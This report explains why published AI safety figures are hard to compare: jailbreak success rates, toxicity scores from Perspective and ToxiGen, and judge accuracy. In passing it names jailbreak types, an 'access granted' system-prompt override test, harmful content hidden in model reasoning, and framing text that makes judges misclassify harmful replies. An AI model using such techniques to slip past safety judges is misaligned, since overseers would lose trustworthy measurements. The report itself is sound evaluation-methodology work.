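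Success rates that can be reproduced also aren't necessarily comparable. Someone could repeat the experiments behind 0.89 and 0.31 and get both numbers again, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the first attack was better, because one attack had 392 chances per goal and the other had one. Because the sets are public, a reader who doubts two developers' figures can make a better comparison by downloading both models and running them on the same goals, with the same response budget and judge, and with attacks tuned equally hard against each model.

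## Comparing toxicity scores

A toxicity score depends on how offensive a classifier rates a model's wording, whereas violation, refusal and attack success rates depend on what the model does with a request. The evaluator gives the model half a sentence to continue or a question to answer, has the classifier rate each resulting text, and averages the ratings or counts those above a cutoff. Developers use different prompts, classifiers and ways of combining the ratings, so toxicity scores from different reports are rarely comparable.

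### RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API

The best-known test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), is older than today's chatbots. It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cuts each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model writes 25 continuations of it, each up to 20 tokens long. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

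Gehman and colleagues used the Perspective API to rate the sentences and the continuations. Perspective is a free online classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built for moderating comments. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of a discussion. A higher rating means that the classifier is more confident the text is toxic, not that the text is more severely toxic, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out in a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool.

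### How the same ratings produce different scores

Gehman and colleagues reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 ratings for each prompt and averages these maximums over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation rated 0.5 or more. Others report the plain mean, as *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) does alongside the first two. For N prompts with K continuations each, where t(p, i) is the rating of continuation i of prompt p:

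expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)

toxicity probability = share of prompts p for which maxᵢ t(p, i) ≥ 0.5

mean toxicity = (1/NK) × Σₚ Σᵢ t(p, i)

In this invented example, each model gets the same 25 ratings on every prompt.

| Model | Ratings per prompt | Mean | Share of texts at 0.5 or more | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 0.05, one of 0.90 | 0.08 | 4% | 0.90 | 100% |
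| B | 25 of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| C | 15 of 0.05, ten of 0.55 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.55 | 100% |

B looks worst by the mean, C by the share of toxic texts and A by the maximum. The cutoff for counting a text as toxic matters just as much. Some researchers use 0.7 instead of 0.5, which would reduce C's share from 40% to zero.

As with the response budget in a jailbreak test, more continuations per prompt raise both the maximum and the toxicity probability. If each continuation has a 4% chance of reaching the cutoff, the toxicity probability is 18% with five continuations, 34% with ten and 64% with 25. All three continuation counts are in use.

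Even the names of the metrics are unreliable. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average rating, and reports a value of 98.41% for Gemma 7B, along with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average can't be higher than the maximum, so the paper must misdescribe at least one of the two figures. Both figures would make sense under Gehman and colleagues' definitions.

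### Three tests called ToxiGen

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) was created to improve classifiers, not to test chatbots. It contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, roughly half toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slurs or swearwords, because classifiers often miss hate expressed politely. Developers have since used the statements in three ways.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta prompted the model with text from the ToxiGen dataset and reported the share of outputs that a ToxiGen classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, labelled toxic. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a similar method. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) also reports a ToxiGen score where lower is better, but calls it average toxicity.

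The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2025) and *Apertus* (Swiss AI Initiative, 2025) report how accurately the models tell toxic statements from neutral ones. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 tested whether models comply with instructions to write toxic sentences about a group.

| Model | What the ToxiGen score measures | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Share of outputs labelled toxic | 0.01 | Lower |
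| Gemma 2 27B | Average toxicity | 38.42 | Lower |
| Apertus 70B | Accuracy at recognising toxic statements | 70.3 | Higher |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Not complying with requests for toxic sentences | 100.0 | Higher |

The toxicity scores for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are the easiest to compare wrongly, because lower is better on both. A 38-point gap between two large companies' chat models is more likely to come from the tests than from the models. Google's earlier report, *Gemma* (2024), supports this reading. It lists a score of 39.59 for the 7B chat model, which is good next to the 61.77 for a similar-sized Mistral model but would be very poor in Meta's table.

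Two tests can also give very different results even when both measure the percentage of toxic outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and found that 39.5% of the responses were toxic, whereas Meta had reported 0.00% for the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat. Meta released the two models a year apart, so the gap is probably due more to differences between the tests than to a change in the models.

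Recognition accuracy is a poor guide to what a model writes. EuroLLM-9B scored 51.5% in the Apertus comparison, about the same as guessing, yet it had one of the lowest attack success rates on HarmBench, at 6.0%. A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias towards one answer. Microsoft found that adding reasoning abilities improved accuracy on either the toxic or the neutral statements, but not on both.

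### Toxicity scores in recent model reports

Toxicity scores were a regular part of open model reports in 2023 and 2024. Meta and Google both reported them, and Google also gave RealToxicityPrompts scores for both generations of Gemma. *Aya Model* (2024), from Cohere's research lab, used Gehman and colleagues' 25-continuation method. The four reports from 2025 that include ToxiGen (Phi-4-reasoning, PARAM-1, Apertus and Olmo 3) use it in all three ways, and Apertus also includes RealToxicityPrompts. Neither the Gemma 4 report nor the Kimi K3 model card, both from 2026, has a toxicity score. Papers on detoxifying models still use both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

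One likely reason for the decline is that chat models now score too well for the tests to separate them. In Ai2's comparison, every model but one scored 100 on ToxiGen, and the exception scored 99.9. On RealToxicityPrompts, 15 of the 20 models in the Apertus comparison scored 0.5 or less on a scale where zero is best.

### Base models, prompts and length

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. Meta labelled 24.60% of the Llama 2 70B base model's outputs toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. A report that compares its own chat model with someone else's base model therefore shows only that chat training reduces toxicity. Meta warned that most of these tests were designed for base models and may miss problems that arise in conversation.

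The prompts matter too, even within RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues measured GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 continuations in three conditions:

- 33% with no prompt
- 48% with non-toxic prompts
- 88% with toxic prompts

Evaluations that report using RealToxicityPrompts may use different parts of it. Cohere tested Aya on only the non-toxic prompts, while *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used only toxic ones, about 1,200 of them.

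Longer outputs give a model more chances to write something offensive, but the classifier may score only part of each output. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* allowed up to 512 tokens per continuation, while Gehman and colleagues allowed 20. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective rates only the first 501 characters of a text, and 512 tokens of English is roughly 2,000 characters. An insult in the last paragraph of a long answer would therefore not affect the rating.

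### False alarms on mentions of minority groups

Toxicity classifiers make some mistakes that can favour one model over another. Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it also flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Hartvigsen and colleagues explain that classifiers learn from online comments, where mentions of minorities often appear in abuse, so they come to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. A model that discusses these groups respectfully may therefore score worse than one that avoids the subject.

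The mix of groups in the prompts can change a model's toxicity score. For the Llama 2 70B base model, the classifier labelled 32.9% of outputs toxic when the prompts were about Mexicans and 16.9% when they were about Chinese people. The figures can't show how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the classifier.

Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. They cite another which found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Cohere advised readers of the Aya results to keep this bias in mind.

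### Rescoring old outputs with a newer classifier

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and users couldn't keep using an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the newer classifier.

They started with RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that Perspective rated as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the paper's text gives the drop as 49%. Some of the changes were clear improvements. For example, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. But even when the classifier improves, its new scores can't be compared with old ones.

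Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, which had been running for only about six months. HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs rated toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had scores in that range. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions, so the rescoring mostly affected close comparisons.

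Developers of detoxification methods often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rescoring the outputs, which could make a new method look better than it was. One method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its outputs, only months after a conference had accepted the method's paper. A new method with the same toxicity would have looked almost ten points better when compared with the older method's published score.

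Using the newer classifier only for the outputs doesn't fix the problem. Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and under the old labels the toxic group includes thousands of prompts that the newer classifier scores as non-toxic. Those prompts lower the group's average toxicity score and make every model look safer.

HELM's scores wouldn't match those from Gehman and colleagues' method even with the same version of Perspective. HELM generates five continuations per prompt and counts identical toxic texts only once, but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same insult five times gets a toxic share of 20% instead of 100%.

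### Repeating published scores after Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score by rating the texts again, or add a new model's scores to an old table. Evaluators who saved each output with its rating can still recalculate their results with a different cutoff.

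Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's ratings for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run another classifier on the same texts to see how closely it agrees with Perspective. The archive can't provide ratings for the outputs of future models. Its ratings also come from a late version of Perspective, so they don't show how Perspective would have rated a text in 2020.

Some evaluators have already switched classifiers. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) used RealToxicityPrompts with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. The Swiss AI Initiative used Llama Guard 3 with a tenth of the prompts, and warned that the results can't be compared with standard RealToxicityPrompts scores. Anyone can download either classifier and keep using the same version.

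### Polite answers to harmful requests

A model can give dangerous help without writing anything rude. A phishing email, for example, works best if it is courteous and well written, so a toxicity classifier would probably rate it close to zero. Clear instructions for tax fraud or a copied chapter of a novel would probably score just as low. For this reason, *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) reports attack success rates as well as Perspective scores on tasks such as economic crime and copyright violations.

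A model's toxicity score can be much lower than its violation rate. Meta reported that 0.02% of Llama 2-Chat 34B's outputs on ToxiGen were toxic, while human raters found violations in about 4% of its responses to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. The raters looked for offensive language but also for other violations, such as help with crimes and bad medical advice, and the prompts were written to elicit them.

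The choice of prompts can produce this gap even when the classifier can detect more than rudeness. In the Apertus comparison, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B both scored 0.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with Llama Guard as the judge. On HarmBench, their attack success rates were 49.4% and 12.0%, respectively. Llama Guard can flag a polite answer that helps with a crime, but the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are half-sentences from web pages, which rarely contain requests for such help.

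## Prompt formats, system prompts and other model settings

Two evaluators can run the same weights on the same prompts with the same judge and still get different safety figures if they choose different settings.

### Chat template

A chat model receives the conversation as one string of text. The chat template adds markers that separate the messages and identify who wrote each one. Chat models learn to refuse in this format, so they may refuse less reliably without it.

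*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing different parts of the prompt template affected attack success rates on three small models. It used 320 HarmBench goals with five prompts each. The table gives the results.

| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
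| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Without start and end markers | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Without role labels | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain instruction format | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama and Gemma look equally safe when tested with their full templates. If an evaluator forgets the templates and gives each model only the request, Llama looks far less safe, with a 21-point gap between the two.

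Leaving out the template can also break a model completely. *ASCII Attack* (2026) ran 640 test cases on Gemma 4 31B with and without its template. Without it, the model wrote degenerate text, which safety classifiers labelled unsafe. A keyword rule counted this text as compliance because it contained no refusal phrases, which produced a 52.5-point difference between the two conditions. That was three to six times the difference found by the other judges, and none of these figures measured a real change in safety.

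Most model files include a template, but the software that runs the model sometimes supplies its own. In the Gemma 4 test, the software's template was about seven tokens longer than the documented one. Even a difference that small could affect safety results. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that an Olmo base model had a harmful-response rate of 42.4% when the response opened with "Okay", but 0.2% when a blank line came before the word. Chat models may be less sensitive, but evaluators should still save the exact text that the model received.

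### System prompt

A system prompt that tells a model to be cautious can have a large effect, as it did on Llama 2's refusals of safe questions and on the HarmBench pass rate of Cisco's security model.

Budathoki and colleagues show that Qwen2.5's template inserts a short default system prompt, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. An evaluator who leaves the system prompt field empty may therefore be testing Qwen2.5 with a system prompt and another model without one.

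Models also differ in how well they follow a system prompt when a user tries to override it. OpenAI tested this with user messages that tried to make the model say "access granted" when the system prompt had forbidden it. The model resisted in 78.0% of tests for gpt-oss-120b, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that a system prompt may offer less protection against jailbreaks on gpt-oss than on o4-mini.

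Instructions to the model may also include a list of tools, such as a web browser. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals associated with tools appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. Evaluators should therefore record which tools are available, even if the test never calls for them.

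### Reasoning mode and effort

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this "thinking" off. This reasoning might help a model notice that a request is harmful, but it might also help the model find a way to comply.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in four sizes of Qwen3, with the same weights in both modes. It used 1,636 harmful prompts from the public sets AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with one response per prompt. The second and third columns give the share of final answers that the judge labelled unsafe.

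| Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points, answer only | Change in points, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | +5.2 |

The rate of unsafe answers rose at every size, although the increase for the 8B model could be due to chance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found larger increases on 2,000 other harmful prompts, from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. However, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and made only the smallest and largest riskier. Whether thinking makes a model safer or riskier may depend on the prompts and the scoring, so a result in one mode can't be assumed to hold in the other.

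More reasoning can also make a model safer. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave gpt-oss-120b requests whose harmful purpose it had to infer. It responded safely to 72% of them at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. When the same requests were spread through a very long text, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. But raising the effort level didn't help under the strong attacks in *Strong but Brittle* (2025).

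These results make an omission in the gpt-oss model card more serious. OpenAI describes its safety results there only as "default performance", without stating the reasoning level. It reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems in a mathematics competition at the low reasoning level and 92.5% at the high level, both without tools. A customer who combines the best mathematics score with the safety scores may be describing a configuration that OpenAI never tested for safety.

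The Gemma 4 model card has a similar gap. Google DeepMind states that it ran its safety tests without filters, but not whether thinking was on. If thinking was off, the finding of "minimal" violations may not apply to users who turn it on. The company does label Gemma 3 27B, an older model, as "no think" in its table of capability results.

Reasoning settings are easy to change by accident. gpt-oss and Gemma 4 read them from the system prompt, so an evaluator who replaces that prompt may also change how much the model reasons. Google DeepMind's sample code for Gemma 4 turns thinking off, so anyone who copies it will test the model without thinking.

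Developers could avoid the ambiguity by testing every mode they offer. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, defines an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate, each measured once with thinking on and once with thinking off. These four rates would also suit text-only models.

### Temperature

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of the requests got more than one label at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

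The overall unsafe rate may change much less than the individual responses. When Latif and colleagues tested a version of Olmo 3 7B at several temperatures, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to temperature 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's own judge classified no responses as compliant, but only because the output had become incoherent.

A difference between temperatures of 0 and 0.7 is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between two rates measured with one response per prompt for a model like this one. The temperature difference matters more when many responses are sampled per prompt.

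### Output length limit

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens in a response, and a reasoning model may reach the limit before it starts its final answer. The evaluator must then decide how to count the missing answer.

Latif and colleagues had this problem with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Even with a limit of 12,000 tokens, it gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. That is 18.3% of the answers but only 11.7% of the prompts, a rate that counts every missing answer as safe. If every missing answer were counted as unsafe, the rate would be 47.9%.

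Latif and colleagues prefer the first figure because a missing answer isn't a refusal. But the prompts the model finished may differ from the ones it didn't. The best solution is to raise the limit and rerun the unfinished prompts. If that costs too much, the evaluator should publish the number of missing answers alongside the rate.

### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

Companies often hide a model's reasoning in their own products, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can usually read its reasoning. A model may write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, and a judge that scores only the answer would rate that response safe.

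The last column of the Qwen3 table counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. On that measure, thinking raised the 8B model's unsafe rate by 5.2 points instead of 1.7, and the increase was too large to be chance. Other studies, including *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), score only the final answer, so their rates aren't comparable with rates that include the reasoning.

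Whether to score only the final answer or the reasoning as well depends on what users will see. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep harmful content out of its reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide bad intentions. It warns developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users. An answer-only rate suits an application that follows this advice, while someone worried about misuse of the downloaded model needs rates for both the answer and the reasoning.

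Judging the two parts separately can also give different results from judging them together. In another test of VibeThinker-3B, Latif and colleagues had a judge label the final answers from 1,600 responses and then the complete responses. In 41 cases, the judge labeled the final answer unsafe but the complete response, which included that answer, safe.

### External filters

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model or block the response afterwards. Either way, the safety figure measures the model and the filter together, as with Cisco's Llama Guard result.

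An evaluator who sees only the output could mistake a filter's refusal for the model's. In the setup for *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), for example, a filter returns a fixed refusal message whenever it finds a request unsafe. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates system-level refusals, which return an error or nothing, from refusals that the model writes. That distinction helps, but it would count the fixed message as a model refusal because the message arrives as ordinary text. Evaluators who control the filter should record whether it flagged each prompt.

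Blocked requests can affect a model's unsafe rate. When Latif and colleagues sent the AILuminate prompts to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's service, 96 of the 1,200 requests were blocked and another 115 got an empty response. Counting all 211 as safe gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% for the responses that the judge could read. The difference is small, but nobody knows what the model itself would have written in those 211 cases, which matters when comparing a hosted model with one run without a filter.

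### Numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It changes the weights slightly, which could turn some refusals into answers or the reverse. OpenAI ran the later stages of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights at 4.25 bits each and released them in that form. Many other models are released at 16 bits, and users compress them afterwards. Those users run a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

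Rounding differences during a calculation can change a model's response even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation mostly to rounding on the graphics chips.

Most of these changes don't affect the verdict, but some do. Latif and colleagues ran Olmo 3 7B twice at temperature 0 and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, or 13 and 17 responses out of 436. A gap of one percentage point between two models could therefore be due to variation between runs.

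Neither experiment measures the effect of quantization, which would require testing the same model at two precisions. The Qwen3 results don't measure it either, because Latif and colleagues ran the two smaller models at 16 bits and the two larger ones at 4 bits. The table therefore allows a fair comparison of thinking modes within each size, but comparisons between sizes are less certain.

### Hosting provider

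Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own computers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers of the same model can differ in their quantization, safety filters and limits on input length. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that providers can save money by serving a smaller or more compressed version than the one they advertise.

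*KBF* (2026) checked whether 11 platforms were serving the models they named, using the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It flagged 12 of 42 platform-model combinations as inconsistent, and ten of those 12 involved closed Claude models. Among the open-weight models, GLM-4.7 failed the check on two of the five platforms that offered it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on every one.

The audit didn't measure refusals, so the effect on safety figures is unknown. But if the model tested isn't the one named, the results aren't reliable evidence about the named model. Weidener and colleagues suggest treating their own refusal rates as results for a model accessed in a particular way, rather than for its weights. Evaluators with enough computing power can avoid the problem by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

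### Recommended or identical settings

An evaluator who compares several models can use each developer's recommended settings or the same settings for all of them. Fu and colleagues used recommended settings for the open models in their study, while Larsen ran all four models with the same temperatures, a 512-token limit and no system prompt.

Testing a model with its developer's recommended settings measures the product as the developer intended it. This is fair to models that work badly under other settings, and it resembles how many customers will use the model. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0 and two limits on which words the model may choose from. However, a developer could also recommend a strict safety prompt that makes its model look good in tests, and anyone who downloads the weights can delete that prompt.

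Testing models with identical settings shows how they behave under equal conditions, so a developer can't gain an advantage through the settings it recommends. But the same settings may suit some models better than others. A limit of 512 tokens might be plenty for a model that answers directly and far too short for one that reasons first. Some settings can't be identical. Larsen kept each model's own chat template, which was sensible given what happened to Gemma 4 without one.

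Running both tests shows how much a model's safety depends on settings that users can change. In this invented example, two models have these violation rates:

| Model | Recommended settings | Identical settings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 18% | 15 points |
| B | 6% | 7% | 1 point |

Model A is the better choice for a company that will keep the recommended settings, but Model B is safer for a company that plans to write its own system prompt. A regulator who expects people to change the settings would probably also consider Model B safer. Either test alone would have supported only one of these conclusions. If every model scores about the same on both tests, the choice of settings hardly matters and readers can trust the ranking more.

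To find out which setting caused the gap, the evaluator can start from the identical settings and switch to the recommended ones one at a time, beginning with the system prompt and the reasoning mode.

### Settings to fix and log before a rerun

- **Model:** the exact version of the weights, their precision, and the hosting provider or the software and hardware.
- **Prompt:** the full text that the model receives, including the chat template, system prompt and list of tools.
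- **Reasoning:** the mode and effort level, and whether earlier reasoning stays in a multi-turn conversation. The developers of gpt-oss and Gemma 4 both advise removing it in most cases.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, any limits on word choice, the random seed and the number of responses per prompt.
- **Length:** the token limit, whether it includes reasoning, and the number of missing answers.
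- **Judged text:** the final answer, the reasoning or both.
- **Filters:** the name and version of each one, and the number of requests and responses it blocked.
- **Date:** the day of the run, since hosted models and filters can change without notice.

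## Allowing for judge error and sampling error

Even when an evaluator has fixed and logged every setting, the rate can be wrong because the judge mislabels responses or because the sampled prompts happen to be unrepresentative. A larger test set reduces sampling error but not judge error. If a judge keeps making the same mistake, adding prompts narrows the confidence interval around a wrong rate.

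### Kinds of judge, and cutoffs

A keyword rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it can't distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish. A trained classifier may do badly on responses unlike its training examples, and a language model that grades with a rubric may give different verdicts when the rubric changes.

People understand context better than any of these, but they are slow and don't always agree. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses. The reviewers' reliability, where 1 means full agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave useful help.

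When a judge gives a graded score, a lower cutoff for "unsafe" catches more unsafe responses but also flags more safe ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a published cutoff of 0.25 for JADES, a judge that splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 on the StrongREJECT rubric as successful attacks. The two scales measure different things, but a response scoring 0.4 on both would count as a successful attack only under the JADES cutoff.

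The cutoff matters less when a judge gives mostly extreme scores. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the average score and the share of scores above 0.5 differed by at most about 5 points for every attack and model. This suggests that most scores were close to 0 or 1, so a somewhat different cutoff would have changed the results little.

### Three judges for the same attacks

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported tests of eight jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They tried each jailbreak with 50 harmful requests on each model, for a total of 150 cases per jailbreak. They judged the results with a keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3 30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives success rates for four of the jailbreaks and the average for all eight.

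| Type of attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompt refined by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but the least successful under the rubric. The keyword rule is clearly wrong about many of these cases, since Vicuna often only translated the request back into English. The classifier also counted more translation attacks as successful than the rubric judge did, but fewer fictional scenarios. These disagreements are harder to settle because nobody had systematically labelled the responses by hand. Qwen3 30B helped create the persuasive prompts and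 guide the refined ones, which may have raised those attacks' scores when it was the judge.

The ranking of models changed less across judges than the ranking of attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, Llama 2 had the lowest attack success rate and Vicuna the highest under all three judges. Using one judge for every model preserved the ranking here, but the size of each gap depended heavily on the judge. The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 was 29 points under the keyword rule, 13 under the rubric and 3 under the classifier.

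### How an accurate judge can report a misleading rate

A judge can agree with a better judge on most responses and still miss every violation. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models use the same rubric to label 900 responses from Qwen2.5 7B to jailbreak prompts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b.

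Llama 3.1 8B judged another 900 responses, from Gemma 3 12B, and labelled 720 as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance. These counts reveal a problem that is hard to see from its 78.0% agreement with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. High agreement was easy to achieve because the reference judge had labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals. Llama's mistakes were also systematic. It labelled most of the compliant answers as evasion, and Bin Safi found that small judges did this especially often when the harmful content was presented as fiction or history.

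These results show that comparing rates from reports that used different judges is risky. All eight judges gave Gemma a lower compliance rate than Qwen. But if one developer had used Gemma 2 9B to judge Qwen and another had used Claude Opus 5 to judge Gemma, the published rates would have been 1.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for Gemma, and readers would have concluded that Qwen was far safer.

Choosing a stronger judge reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was still 2.0 times the lowest for Qwen and 2.7 times for Gemma. Human annotators who labelled a sample of the responses found more compliance than the reference judge did, with estimated rates of 27.1% against 16.5% for Qwen and 28.2% against 14.9% for Gemma. The samples were small, but they suggest even the reference judge missed some harmful answers.

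Mu compared six judging methods with human labels. One of the two test sets contained 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's method was 85.5% accurate on this set, but a judge that called every response a failure would be 77.9% accurate. Mu's figures imply that the method caught 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures. It would therefore report a success rate of 25.8%, compared with 22.1% from the human labels. The missed successes partly offset the wrongly flagged failures, which might not happen on another set.

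JADES did best on both of Mu's test sets, with an accuracy of 95.2% on the harder one and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The StrongREJECT rubric came second and HarmBench's classifier third. The people who created each test set had also proposed one of the judges, which could have given that judge an advantage, but JADES did best even on the set made for JailMeter. Mu ran every method except HarmBench's classifier on the same language model, so the results compare the grading methods rather than the judges as their developers released them.

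The wording around a harmful answer can also change a verdict. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short framing texts to 600 replies without altering the replies. One text changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different text changed 12.3% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation. The effect also depends on the rubric. With a rubric that included an instruction to ignore tone and framing, GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.7% of its verdicts.

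The framing led GPT-4o-mini to change its verdict on 39% of the harmful replies from Vicuna and 26% of those from Llama 2, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If models added such framing themselves, the judge would miss more of Vicuna's violations than GPT-4's and make Vicuna look safer than it is.

### The judge-error formula

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that answers yes or no. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe responses that it flags by mistake. Together with the model's true violation rate, they determine the rate that the evaluator should expect to see:

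expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still compare them unfairly. In their example, both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it gives them different scores because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The true-positive and false-positive rates below follow from the published scores and accuracy.

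| Model | True rate | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

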